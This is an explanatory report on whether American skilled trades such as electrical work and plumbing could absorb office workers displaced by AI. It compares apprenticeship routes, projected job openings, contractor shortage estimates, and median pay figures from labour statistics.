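# Can the skilled trades absorb office workers displaced by AI? Apprenticeship pay, union entry and age barriers

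## What does moving from an office job to a skilled trade involve?

The skilled trades are manual occupations that take years of training, such as electrician, plumber, pipefitter, carpenter, heating and cooling mechanic and lineworker. People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over much office work often recommend the trades as a safer career. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, advises people to "train to be a plumber" because he thinks it will be a long time before AI is good at handling physical objects (CP24, 2025).

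Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, worries that too few people want to staff factories and AI data centres while American schooling concentrates on the four-year degree (Lake, 2026, *'Plumbers regularly earn more than lawyers'*). Mike Rowe, a television presenter whose foundation pays for trade-school scholarships, was making a similar case years before ChatGPT appeared. Albert Edwards, a strategist at the bank Société Générale who is known for his pessimism, wrote that at 18 he would now skip university and "become an electrician or similar trade" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'If I was 18 now, there is no way I would go'*).

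Trade associations and trade schools repeat the advice, but they have a stake in it because contractors want apprentices and schools want students. In Axios' *Gen Z is building an AI-resistant college backup plan*, John Zink of the PHCC Educational Foundation, which serves plumbing and heating contractors, speaks of "high demand jobs that AI can't take". They may still be right, though Axios adds that robots can already do some of the layout and measuring on building sites.

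Nearly all of these advocates have young people in mind. Edwards imagines being 18, and Farley asks where "all of our kids" should go. Annie Lowrey's *Atlantic* article, quoted at length in *In the age of AI, should we tell our kids to become* (Alter, 2026), points to soaring demand for "20-something pipe fitters and crane operators". Young people also seem to be the ones responding. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) reports that the number of registered apprentices aged 24 and under rose 20 percent between 2022 and 2024, but notes that researchers know very little about how many people are changing course because of AI. Advice that suits a school-leaver may not suit a 45-year-old whose job has been eliminated.

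Jennifer Schwab Wangers, who runs a company that supplies technical education programmes, accepts in Kiplinger's *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of an AI Employment Crisis* that the trades are short of workers. But she objects to employers and policymakers treating them as a universal solution, because a professional with 15 years in another field would face a large cut in income and physically demanding work. She also argues that companies designed their existing trade programmes to fill shortages, and that even a major expansion of training would help only some of those who lose office jobs. The article is an opinion piece, and Wangers gives no figures for training places to support her argument about scale.

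### From applicant to journeyman

Electricians are a good example of how a trade career progresses, because the stages are formal and most states license the work. The stated entry requirements are low. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics says entrants typically need a high school diploma or equivalent and no experience in a related occupation.

Applicants first have to find a place, either by applying to a training programme or by persuading a contractor to take on a beginner. The standard form of training is the registered apprenticeship, which combines a paid job with classroom instruction under standards that the US Department of Labor or a state agency approves. Unlike a college student, an apprentice needs an employer with work to offer from the start.

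Training then takes four or five years. Each year, the apprentice typically does 2,000 hours of paid work, or 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, in addition to classes in electrical theory, mathematics, blueprint reading, the electrical code, safety and first aid. Apprentices earn less than trained workers, usually a set percentage of the full rate that rises as they progress. People with electrical experience from the military or construction may qualify for a shorter programme. The Bureau mentions no such credit for office experience, so an accountant or a marketing manager should expect to serve the full term.

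An apprentice who completes the programme becomes a journeyman, or "journey worker" in official texts, and may work without supervision, subject to state and local licensing rules. Most states require an examination on the National Electrical Code and local codes. Some journeymen later qualify as master electricians, become supervisors or start their own businesses; about 7 percent of electricians are self-employed. Late entrants, who start at about 40 or older, have less time to reach these positions. Someone who starts at 45 and has no delays becomes a journeyman at 49 or 50.

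### The routes in

Unions and contractors' associations both sponsor apprenticeships. In union programmes, people apply to a joint apprenticeship committee, which the union and its contractors run, and compete with that year's other applicants. The committee selects apprentices, trains them and places them with employers. In non-union programmes, applicants usually start by getting a job with a participating firm, which then sends them to classes that an association or a school provides.

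Some electrical contractors also run their own training schemes, which combine classes with work on site, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that these are not recognised apprenticeship programmes. Licensing rules vary by state, so anyone offered a place would do well to ask the state board whether the hours count towards a licence before spending several years in the scheme.

A beginner can also start as a helper, carrying materials and assisting trained workers, and move into an apprenticeship later. Helper jobs let former office workers find out whether they can tolerate the work before committing to an apprenticeship, and give contractors some evidence about candidates who have only held desk jobs. But time spent as a helper may add to the four or five years an apprenticeship takes.

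Trade school students take classes before getting a job, which reverses the usual order. Graduates usually receive credit towards an apprenticeship, but they still need an employer to take them on, and they don't earn a wage while they study. How much school matters depends on the trade. The Bureau lists a certificate beyond high school as the typical entry requirement for heating and cooling mechanics, but a high school diploma for electricians, lineworkers and elevator installers.

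### What AI has done to office jobs so far

The number of office workers who will need any of these routes depends on how much office work AI removes, and national figures do not yet show mass displacement. US unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, down from 4.1 percent in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

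Hiring is nevertheless weak. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. The labour force also shrank by 178,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), and the unemployment rate can fall when people stop looking for work, even if no one finds a job. The economist Dean Baker cautioned against reading much into one month. Job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which by most estimates is enough to keep unemployment from rising while net immigration is close to zero.

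The best evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarise the August 2026 update of their Stanford study, "Canaries in the Coal Mine". They use ADP payroll records to compare occupations in which AI can do much of the work, such as customer service and software development, with those in which it can do little. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of the same age group in less exposed ones. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier.

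That 19 percent is a relative figure that combines two changes, not a 19 percent fall in jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the least exposed. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the adjustment seems to come mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with layoffs playing a smaller part. Most of those affected are therefore young people who were not hired, rather than displaced workers, and a five-year apprenticeship is much easier to start at 23 than at 50.

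Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI is responsible for the gap. Some evidence points to AI, since the gap persists when they exclude technology firms and control for exposure to interest-rate rises, and it kept widening well after rates had peaked. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it opened before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the ADP sample does.

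Layoffs are a more direct but less reliable measure of displacement. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, economists at Goldman Sachs, put the number of job cuts that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026 at 208,000, or about 5,000 a month nationwide. Dong and Briggs include only cuts that a company publicly blamed on AI, so they miss hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman's modelling in June put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects.

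Companies can also blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. Yoder mentions economists who suspect that many layoffs attributed to AI are corrections for over-hiring during the pandemic. Monthly figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas give that suspicion some support. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of the month's total, but for only 1,265 in October, although business use of AI was growing over the same period. Steady replacement of staff by software would be unlikely to cause such a drop, but a change in how companies explain their cuts could. In July, Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts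 his statement with the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive.

Age seems to count against those who do lose a job. Goldman found that AI layoffs hurt workers aged 35 and older the most, with job searches running about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

### Who has forecast the loss of a quarter of white-collar jobs?

White-collar jobs are office, professional, managerial and administrative jobs. The loss of a quarter of them, well over ten million in the United States, is a hypothetical scenario, and nothing in the 2026 data comes close to it. Several people have predicted or modelled losses of about that size, but they count different groups of workers over different periods, and press reports often blur these differences.

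Farley's forecast is the largest. He told the Aspen Ideas Festival in 2025 that AI will "replace literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S." He didn't say when, and Lake reports no calculation behind the forecast.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made a narrower claim, which Ishtiaque (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs*, gives as the disruption of half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The headline omits "entry-level", which changes the forecast. Half of entry-level jobs would equal a quarter of all white-collar jobs only if half of all white-collar jobs were entry-level. Anthropic's official position is more guarded. The company wrote in a June 2026 policy paper that some displacement may be unavoidable, "though we cannot say how much" (Anthropic, 2026). Senator Mark Warner warned that unemployment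 among recent college graduates might reach 25 percent within two to three years (Fortune, 2025).

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, comes closest to working out this scenario in detail. It models "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) up to 2030. In its extreme case, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by that year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Employment in these occupations falls by more than 20 percent, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), and unemployment across the economy reaches nearly 12 percent. In the middle case, cognitive employment falls by about 4 percent, and in the mildest, unemployment rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. Korinek and colleagues call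 these cases "not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them.

The model also understates how hard it is to change careers. It includes some friction, since "a software engineer may find it difficult to become an electrician", and job searches across occupations take longer. But a worker who does switch earns the going wage in the new occupational group at once, so the model leaves out the years on apprentice pay.

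J.P. Morgan Wealth Management describes a scenario in which AI puts 24 million knowledge jobs at risk worldwide over five years. If two-thirds of the effect fell on the United States, the American share would be 16 million, or about 3 million a year, according to Open Magazine's *AI Could Put 24 Million Jobs at Risk in Five Years*. The bank thinks it more likely that people's tasks will change. Briggs, at Goldman, estimates that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers, or 15 million people, over a decade. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces that figure back to an August 2025 estimate of 6 to 7 percent. Briggs's estimate covers all occupations, not only office jobs, and assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15 percent. Spread evenly over ten years, 15 million people would be 125,000 a month, about 25 times the rate of layoffs that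 companies have so far announced and blamed on AI.

Briggs expects the job losses to come unevenly over time, because he finds in historical data that companies cut automatable jobs mostly in recessions and do not restore them afterwards. Korinek and colleagues leave the business cycle out of their model, but almost all of the difference between their three scenarios still comes after 2027, so the calm figures of 2026 are compatible with any of them. If Briggs is right about the timing, displaced office workers would start looking for apprenticeships during a downturn, when contractors tend to have the least work to give a beginner.

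## How many office workers would need places, and how many openings are there?

Losing a quarter of American white-collar jobs would displace about 13 million workers if the term covers only office-based occupations, and about 21 million if it also covers sales, teaching and the health professions. The trades, defined broadly to include all construction and repair occupations from elevator installers to bicycle repairers, now have 12.5 million jobs, fewer than even the smaller number of displaced workers.

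### A quarter of how many jobs?

The number of office workers depends on which occupational groups count as white-collar. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives employment in each group in May 2025, out of 155.5 million jobs. The narrow count includes the groups whose members mostly work at desks. The broad count adds three groups whose members mostly work in shops, classrooms and hospitals.

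| Occupational group | Jobs, May 2025 | A quarter (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 11,132,700 | 2.78 |
| Business and financial | 10,537,240 | 2.63 |
| Computing and mathematics | 5,260,110 | 1.32 |
| Architecture and engineering | 2,617,130 | 0.65 |
| Science | 1,473,260 | 0.37 |
| Legal | 1,305,620 | 0.33 |
| Arts, design and media | 2,046,290 | 0.51 |
| Office and administrative support | 17,753,430 | 4.44 |
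| Narrow count | 52,125,780 | 13.03 |
| Sales | 13,424,300 | 3.36 |
| Teaching and libraries | 9,100,570 | 2.28 |
| Health practitioners and technicians | 9,823,860 | 2.46 |
| Broad count | 84,474,510 | 21.12 |

The narrow count is a third of all the jobs in the survey, and the broad count is 54 percent. Both include some jobs that aren't office work. Office support includes 329,000 postal mail carriers, and the arts group includes florists and professional athletes. Sales is a bigger problem, because 7.7 million of its 13.4 million workers are cashiers, shop assistants and other retail staff, whom few people would call white-collar. Without these retail workers, a quarter of the broad count is 19.2 million.

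The survey also leaves out the self-employed, so it undercounts both office workers and tradespeople. The narrow count fits a scenario about office work better, and it makes the advice to learn a trade look more workable.

### How large are the trades?

Construction and extraction occupations had 6,425,160 jobs in May 2025, and installation, maintenance and repair had 6,086,190. Many of these jobs are not in the skilled trades. The construction group includes 1.1 million labourers and more than 200,000 workers in oil, gas and mining, and the repair group includes 1.5 million general maintenance workers.

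The occupations people usually call trades are much smaller. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 757,220 electricians, 670,090 carpenters, 465,840 plumbers and pipefitters, 409,670 heating and cooling mechanics and 131,070 power-line workers, a total of 2.4 million jobs. Thirteen million displaced office workers would outnumber everyone in these trades by more than five to one, and electricians alone by 17 to one.

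### What is an opening?

A trade can take in newcomers without growing, because people leave it all the time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics therefore projects openings as well as growth. Its *Occupational openings and separations* defines an occupation's openings as its net new jobs plus the jobs of people who stop working altogether or move to a different occupation, so an electrician who leaves one contractor for another does not create an opening.

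For electricians, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 72,700 openings a year from 2025 to 2035. That adds up to 727,000 over the decade, close to the 821,000 jobs electricians held in 2025, including the self-employed. But the Bureau expects the trade to add only 75,900 jobs over that period, or about 7,600 a year. The other 65,000 openings a year, nine in ten, come from people leaving the trade.

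Retirement probably accounts for fewer of these openings than talk of an ageing workforce suggests. About a fifth of electricians are over 55, according to Anirban Basu, chief economist of Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), which represents mainly non-union contractors (*Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds*, Construction Executive, 2026). If all of them retired within ten years, they would free about 16,000 jobs a year, a quarter of the replacement openings. Most of the rest must come from younger people who change occupation or stop working. The same job can also open several times in a decade if newcomers don't stay, so 727,000 openings would provide fewer lasting careers than that.

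An opening is also not necessarily a place for a beginner, because a contractor who loses a journeyman will often want another journeyman. Construction apprenticeships produced only about 40,000 journeymen in fiscal 2025, according to an ABC estimate in the trade magazine Contractor.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 587,000 openings a year across all construction and extraction occupations from 2025 to 2035. It projected 608,100 a year for installation, maintenance and repair in its previous edition, which covers 2024 to 2034. The total is about 1.2 million openings a year, which is good enough for a rough comparison even though the periods differ by a year.

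That total overstates the openings in skilled trades. About 137,000 of the construction openings are for labourers and helpers, who earn a median of $46,680 a year. Another 148,700 are for general maintenance workers, who earn a median of $49,590. Both medians, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, are below the $50,980 median for all American workers. Without these two groups, about 900,000 openings a year remain, but they still include jobs for roofers, car mechanics and site supervisors. Contractors are unlikely to hire a supervisor who has never worked in the trade.

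### How many openings could displaced workers take?

The share of displaced workers who would find a place depends mostly on how many other people keep applying. The table gives this share as a percentage, first for the narrow count of 13 million displaced workers and then for the broad count of 21 million. It uses all 1.2 million openings a year and assumes that the job losses happen within the period shown.

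| Share of openings going to displaced workers | Places over five years | Proportion placed | Places over ten years | Proportion placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.6 million | 5% / 3% | 1.2 million | 9% / 6% |
| A quarter | 1.5 million | 11% / 7% | 3.0 million | 23% / 14% |
| Half | 3.0 million | 23% / 14% | 6.0 million | 46% / 28% |
| All | 6.0 million | 46% / 28% | 12.0 million | 92% / 57% |

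The bottom row could not happen in practice, because it requires that no school-leaver, immigrant or returning tradesperson enter any construction or repair job in the country for ten years. Even then, about a million displaced office workers would be without a place.

A quarter of the openings already seems a high share for displaced workers to get. If firms keep hiring fewer young people for office work, more young people will want the same places, and most will be willing to start at the bottom. A quarter would be 1.5 million places over five years, enough for about one in nine displaced workers. Without the labouring and general maintenance jobs, it would be 1.1 million places, or one in eleven. A quarter of the electricians' openings would be about 91,000 places over five years, enough for fewer than one displaced worker in a hundred.

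These figures rest on projections for an economy with much less disruption than in the scenario. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the American economy will add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, less than half the number that would disappear in the narrow case. It projects a loss of 752,100 jobs in office and administrative support, compared with 4.4 million in the scenario, and 7.3 percent growth in computing employment.

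The Bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and that the economy will be at full employment in 2035. It says that if technology moves much faster, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results". Because it assumes full employment, the Bureau matches the number of jobs to the number of workers, so displaced office workers would take many of the projected openings from people who would otherwise have filled them.

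A collapse in office work could reduce the number of openings. Some tradespeople now leave for desk jobs such as estimating or project management, and fewer could do so if those jobs were disappearing. People also tend to stay in their jobs during a recession. Data-centre construction adds openings, but the Bureau already accounts for rising electricity demand in its forecast for electricians.

### Where do the shortage figures come from?

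ABC estimated in January 2026 that construction would need 349,000 "net new workers" that year and 456,000 in 2027. Advocates of the trades often cite a shortage of several hundred thousand workers, which sounds like a count of current openings.

ABC calculates these figures with its own model, which converts forecast growth in construction spending into jobs at a rate of about 3,450 for each extra $1 billion, based on the past relationship between the two. It then adjusts for current vacancies, unemployment in the industry and expected retirements. Basu says in Construction Executive that retirements account for most of the 2026 figure. Most of the workers ABC calls "net new" would therefore replace people who retire, and the official count of openings also includes the jobs those retirees leave. Adding the 349,000 to the 1.2 million openings would count many of the same jobs twice.

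Even if the 349,000 places were additional, they would be enough for fewer than 3 percent of the displaced workers in the narrow case. At ABC's rate of 3,450 jobs per $1 billion of construction spending, creating 13 million jobs would take about $3.8 trillion a year in extra spending.

The estimate also varies widely from year to year. ABC put the need at 439,000 for 2025 and at more than half a million in each of the two years before that, according to Construction Dive's *Construction's new worker demand drops to 350,000 in 2026*. Employers reported 188,000 construction vacancies in August 2025, the lowest rate in nearly a decade (Roofing Contractor, 2025), though later data put the figure nearer 213,000. A year later there were 251,000, according to Glass Magazine's *Construction Layoffs Fall to All-Time Low in August* (2026). Vacancies are counted on a single day and ABC's estimate covers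 a whole year, so the two need not match. But vacancies are the closest thing to a count of places open now, and there is about one for every 50 displaced workers in the narrow case.

ABC's member contractors have good reason to prefer a high estimate, though this doesn't make it wrong. If more people train for construction, the larger supply of workers holds down labour costs. In its January release, ABC warns that shortages will put "further upward pressure on labor costs", and its president uses the figures to argue for a new visa system for foreign workers and for ABC's own approach to training.

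The White House figure is less well supported. *President Donald J. Trump Modernizes American Workforce Programs* (2025), a fact sheet about an executive order on job training, puts the shortage of construction workers in 2024 at "447,00", presumably a misprint for 447,000, and gives no source or method. According to the Commerce Department, construction vacancies reached a record of about 450,000 early in 2024 and fell to about 300,000 by September, roughly their average over the previous seven years. If the 447,000 came from that peak, the White House presented an exceptional month as the shortage for the year.

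From February 2024, construction employment rose by nearly as much as vacancies fell. The Commerce Department takes this as a sign that employers were filling the jobs.

The same fact sheet attributes to the Bureau of Labor Statistics a projected annual shortage of close to half a million skilled tradespeople, but the Bureau says it does not project an overall labour shortage or surplus. The White House may have mistaken projected openings for a shortage, which would count every retirement as an unfilled job. The number helped justify the administration's promised plan to support more than a million apprenticeships a year.

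The building trades unions deny that there is a shortage. In the union federation NABTU's *The U.S. Does Not Have a Skilled Craft Labor Shortage* (2026), its president, Sean McGarvey, blames developers and contractors who plan projects without arranging for workers, and firms that have relied on cheap labour instead of training people. NABTU has an interest in denying a shortage, because it wants developers to hire union labour and a shortage would help its non-union competitors argue for other sources of workers.

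Some evidence supports contractors' claim that trained workers are scarce. Unemployment among construction workers was 3.5 percent in September 2026, and hourly pay had risen by 4.3 percent in a year, faster than in the economy as a whole, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026). In October the rate was 3.6 percent, against 4.1 percent across all industries, although construction employment fell by 3,000, according to Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026). Layoffs in August were the lowest since records began in December 2000.

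But contractors are short of trained workers at the wages they now offer. Suppose a firm cannot find five electricians. If it raises its pay, two trained electricians might return from other kinds of work, and a customer might put off a project that is now too expensive, so that the firm needs three fewer. The shortage would end without anyone new entering the trade. This fits the Associated General Contractors' own complaint that the number of jobseekers with construction experience has fallen sharply. A laid-off marketing manager has no such experience and could not fill those vacancies.

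### Are the openings where the office workers live?

National totals are also a good guide only if people can take a job anywhere in the country. Construction and extraction make up 4.1 percent of American employment, but 9.1 percent in Wyoming and 8.1 percent in North Dakota, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Among metropolitan areas, the highest shares are in Midland and Odessa in Texas, at 14.8 and 12.8 percent, followed by Farmington in New Mexico. None of these oil and gas areas is a major centre of office work, and all are small, so their high shares do not amount to many jobs.

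Nationally, there are about eight office jobs, on the narrow count, for every job in construction and extraction. Losing a quarter of those office jobs would displace about two workers for each construction job. The ratio would be higher in big office cities: if half of a city's jobs were office jobs and 3 percent were in construction, the same loss would displace more than four workers for each construction job.

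The sharpest shortages are also local. Basu says they are worse near industrial megaprojects such as semiconductor plants, and that data centres have caused a surge in demand for electricians who can do precision wiring. Elsewhere, builders may have little work to offer. The National Association of Home Builders' *Data Center Boom Helps Offset Softer Construction Hiring* (2026) reports that construction vacancies fell in August 2026 even though data-centre construction was up 46 percent on the year. Basu attributes the mixed picture to weak housebuilding alongside booming data-centre work. *Construction's labor market turnover sped up in October* (Phillips, 2026) reports that vacancies, hires, resignations and layoffs were all higher that month than a year earlier, though contractors' experience of this depended on what they built.

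A 24-year-old who rents can follow this work more easily than a 48-year-old with a mortgage, children at school and a partner whose job is in the same city. The move may also be temporary, because a large project needs most of its electricians only until it is finished. State licensing rules can complicate a move halfway through training. Electricians who don't move still travel to different sites, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that some have to commute long distances.

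Some maintenance work exists wherever office workers live, because almost every building has wiring that someone has to repair. For someone who can't move, this work is a better prospect than a megaproject two states away. But it depends on local customers, and a city that had lost a quarter of its office jobs would have emptier offices and households with less to spend on repairs.

### When would the numbers fit?

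The trades have more than enough openings for the workers AI is displacing at the present rate. Companies have publicly blamed AI for about 60,000 job cuts a year, which equals 5 percent of annual openings in construction and repair. Goldman's higher estimate, a net loss of 11,000 jobs a month, equals 11 percent of those openings over a year. Contractors might still prefer other applicants.

A moderate increase would also be manageable. The 4 percent fall in the middle scenario from Anthropic's research institute would mean a loss of about 3.4 million jobs on the broad count. If displaced workers got a quarter of the openings over five years, more than 40 percent of them could have places, which is probably more than would want one.

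The best argument for optimism is that only some displaced workers would try to enter a trade. Others would find different office work, move into health care, retire early or live on a partner's income. If one in ten of the 13 million wanted a trade, those 1.3 million people would need about 22 percent of the openings over five years, or 11 percent over ten. That is still a large share for people with no experience, but it's no longer absurd. The other nine in ten would need other work or another source of income.

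Office employment could also shrink slowly and without many layoffs. If a working life lasts about 40 years and office workers are spread evenly across it, about a quarter of them will retire in any ten years. Firms could then cut a quarter of their office jobs in a decade by not replacing the people who retire. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says technology has usually changed occupations gradually, because employers need time to work out how to use it. The bureau's new ranking of occupations by exposure to AI puts 206 in the highest category. TechInformed explains that a higher ranking means AI can help with or do more of an occupation's tasks, not that the jobs are predicted to disappear.

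A gradual decline would spare many mid-career workers, but other people, mostly young, would never get one of those 13 million office jobs. They would compete for the same 1.2 million openings a year.

Stricter immigration enforcement might free some places. The Associated General Contractors estimates that 35 percent of construction workers are immigrants. A National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reported by Fortune (2026), found that construction employment among likely undocumented workers fell by 7.5 percent in areas with recent immigration raids. It is unclear how many of those jobs would suit former office workers, and contractors that lose workers may fall behind schedule rather than replace them.

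Finally, a wider definition of the trades could include production occupations, which have 8.6 million jobs, including 416,000 welders and 287,000 machinists. Adding them to construction and repair brings the total to 21.1 million, almost exactly a quarter of the broad white-collar count. But the production group also includes bakers, butchers and sewing machine operators, and the Bureau expects it to shrink slightly by 2035 as factories automate. Its mean wage is $51,600, compared with $65,360 in construction and extraction. The wider definition adds openings mainly by including jobs that need less training and pay less, and few people mean those jobs when they advise office workers to learn a trade.

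## How does pay in the trades compare with pay in office jobs?

A typical American tradesperson earns about $60,000 a year, more than most clerical workers but much less than most managers, analysts and software developers. The table ranks eight trades and ten office jobs by median pay in May 2025, using figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The office jobs include customer service and software development, which are among the most exposed to AI. The rest are large occupations that also consist mostly of handling information.

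| Median pay, May 2025 | Trade | Office job |
|---|---|---|
| $135,980 | | Software developers |
| $109,910 | Elevator installers | |
| $105,770 | | General and operations managers |
| $101,860 | | Management analysts |
| $95,320 | Power-line workers | |
| $83,680 | | Accountants and auditors |
| $78,760 | | Market research analysts |
| $76,410 | Boilermakers | |
| $63,800 | Plumbers and pipefitters | |
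| $63,190 | Electricians | |
| $62,890 | | Computer support specialists |
| $61,010 | Heating and cooling mechanics | |
| $60,580 | Carpenters | |
| $55,440 | Roofers | |
| $50,670 | | Bookkeeping clerks |
| $48,310 | | Secretaries and administrative assistants |
| $45,010 | | General office clerks |
| $44,770 | | Customer service representatives |

Median pay for all construction trades was $58,150, compared with $50,980 for all American workers. The medians for plumbers, electricians, heating and cooling mechanics, and carpenters are within about $3,200 of each other, so median pay is little reason to choose one of these four trades over another.

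Pay varies widely within a trade. According to BLS's *Electricians*, a tenth of electricians earn less than $42,640 and a tenth earn more than $108,510. Some of that variation depends on the type of employer. The median is $79,820 for electricians in government and $74,550 in manufacturing, but $61,570 at electrical contractors. Contractors employ two-thirds of all electricians, while government and manufacturing together employ about 9 percent.

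### What do the medians leave out?

The medians come from BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, a survey of employers that covers basic pay, hazard pay, commissions and production bonuses, but not overtime, shift premiums, other bonuses or the cost of benefits.

The survey leaves out overtime, which is common among electricians, so many take home more than its figures suggest. It also leaves out year-end bonuses. Consulting firms usually pay these on top of salary, according to BLS's *Management Analysts*.

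For hourly workers, BLS calculates annual pay by multiplying the hourly wage by 2,080, which is 40 hours a week for 52 weeks. Construction workers who have unpaid gaps between projects earn less than this. The median electrician makes $30.38 an hour, and so loses about $1,215 for each week without work, or nearly $10,000 over two months.

The medians also understate what trained tradespeople earn. BLS's *Classification principles* place apprentices in the trade they are learning and helpers in a separate category. The median for electricians therefore includes both journeymen on full pay and apprentices earning a fraction of it.

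The survey does not give a separate median for journeymen, but a rough calculation shows how large the effect might be. If a fifth of plumbers were apprentices and all of them earned less than the median, the middle journeyman would earn more than 60 percent of all plumbers. In construction, the median plumber earns $63,270 and the top quarter earn more than $83,360, according to *Highest Paid Occupations in Construction in 2025* (2026), the National Association of Home Builders' analysis of the same survey. That would put the journeyman median at roughly $71,000, about 13 percent above the official figure.

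Other classification rules matter less. BLS groups supervisors who spend at least a fifth of their time doing trade work with the workers they supervise, which probably raises median pay a little. It also groups unlicensed workers with licensed ones who do the same work, which probably lowers it.

The mean wage in construction and extraction was $65,360 in May 2025, below the national mean of $69,770, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But the median was $59,540, well above the national median. The two comparisons differ because surgeons, executives and other very high earners pull up the national mean, while pay in construction is less spread out. High earners also pull up the mean in some office jobs, such as general and operations management, where the median was $105,770 and the mean was $134,940. The median is the better guide to what an ordinary member of an occupation earns.

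Industry averages are even less suitable. The Design-Build Institute of America's *Construction Employment Holds Steady as Nonresidential Sectors Drive Annual Gains* (2026) gives average hourly earnings in construction as $41.20 in May 2026. That would be about $85,700 for a full year, but the average includes managers and office staff. Of the nearly 400 construction occupations for which BLS publishes wages, only 46 are construction trades, according to NAHB.

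The May 2025 medians are now somewhat out of date. According to the DBIA figures, average hourly earnings in construction rose by 4.4 percent in the following year, compared with 3.4 percent across the private sector. If electricians' pay rose at the construction rate, their median would have been about $66,000 by May 2026. One year of slightly faster growth does little to close a gap of tens of thousands of dollars.

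### How realistic is six-figure pay?

Elevator installation is the only trade in the table with median pay above $100,000. It is also the only trade among the 20 best-paid occupations in construction, according to NAHB, and a quarter of the installers in that industry earn at least $136,320. A power-line worker earning the median wage would pass $100,000 with about 70 hours of overtime a year at time and a half. But there are fewer than one-fifth as many line workers as electricians, and elevator installation is not among the ten largest construction occupations.

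Six-figure pay is uncommon in the larger trades. A little over a tenth of electricians earn that much before overtime. Only a quarter of plumbers in construction earn more than $83,360, and only a quarter of carpenters more than $77,390.

Overtime can make up the difference, but it takes many hours. An electrician on the median wage who earned time and a half would need about 810 extra hours to reach $100,000, which means working more than 55 hours a week all year. Someone on the median government wage of $79,820 would need only about seven extra hours a week.

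Trade pay compares better with salaried pay when people work long hours. Suppose an electrician and a management analyst each earn the median for their occupation and work 50 hours a week, and only the electrician gets overtime pay. The electrician would make about $86,900 and the analyst $101,860, a gap of about $15,000. If both worked 40 hours, the gap would be nearly $39,000.

Pay also varies by location. Registered nurses' mean pay, for example, ranges from about $77,000 in Alabama and South Dakota to $150,280 in California, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Tradespeople can probably also earn much more in some states than in others, but a displaced worker who moved for higher pay might spend much of the gain on housing.

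Promotion is another way to reach six figures. Supervisors of construction trades earn a median of $80,000, and a quarter earn at least $101,220. Most of the highest-paid jobs in construction are in management.

Stories about rich plumbers are often about people who own plumbing businesses. The BLS survey cannot be used to check these stories because it excludes the self-employed and the owners of unincorporated firms. It does include salaried executives of incorporated companies, and median pay for chief executives in construction is $198,000, but that is pay for running a company. A business owner's income is also partly a return on the money they invested and the risk they took, and many owners make much less.

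Among employees, plumbers do not regularly earn more than lawyers, contrary to the headline of Lake's article. In the construction industry, median pay for lawyers is about $190,000, three times the median for plumbers.

### How much more do union members earn?

In construction and extraction occupations, full-time union members had median weekly earnings of $1,492 in 2024, 53 percent more than the $974 earned by non-union workers, according to BLS. In installation, maintenance and repair, union members earned $1,457, 31 percent more than the $1,113 earned by non-union workers.

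CBCTC's *Union membership up 400,000 in '25* reports more recent figures for the construction industry as a whole, with median weekly pay in 2025 of $1,585 for union workers and $1,132 for non-union workers. The difference is $453 a week, or more than $23,000 over a full year. CBCTC is a building trades council with an interest in publicising the gap, but it takes its figures from BLS, and its numbers for 2024 match the official ones. The figures cover everyone in the industry, including office staff, so they are a less precise guide to trade pay than the figures by occupation.

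These figures are not directly comparable with the medians in the table, which come from a survey of employers. BLS's *Union Members* (2026) uses interviews with households and includes any overtime that people usually work. Its 2025 sample was also smaller than usual because the government shutdown prevented BLS from collecting data that October.

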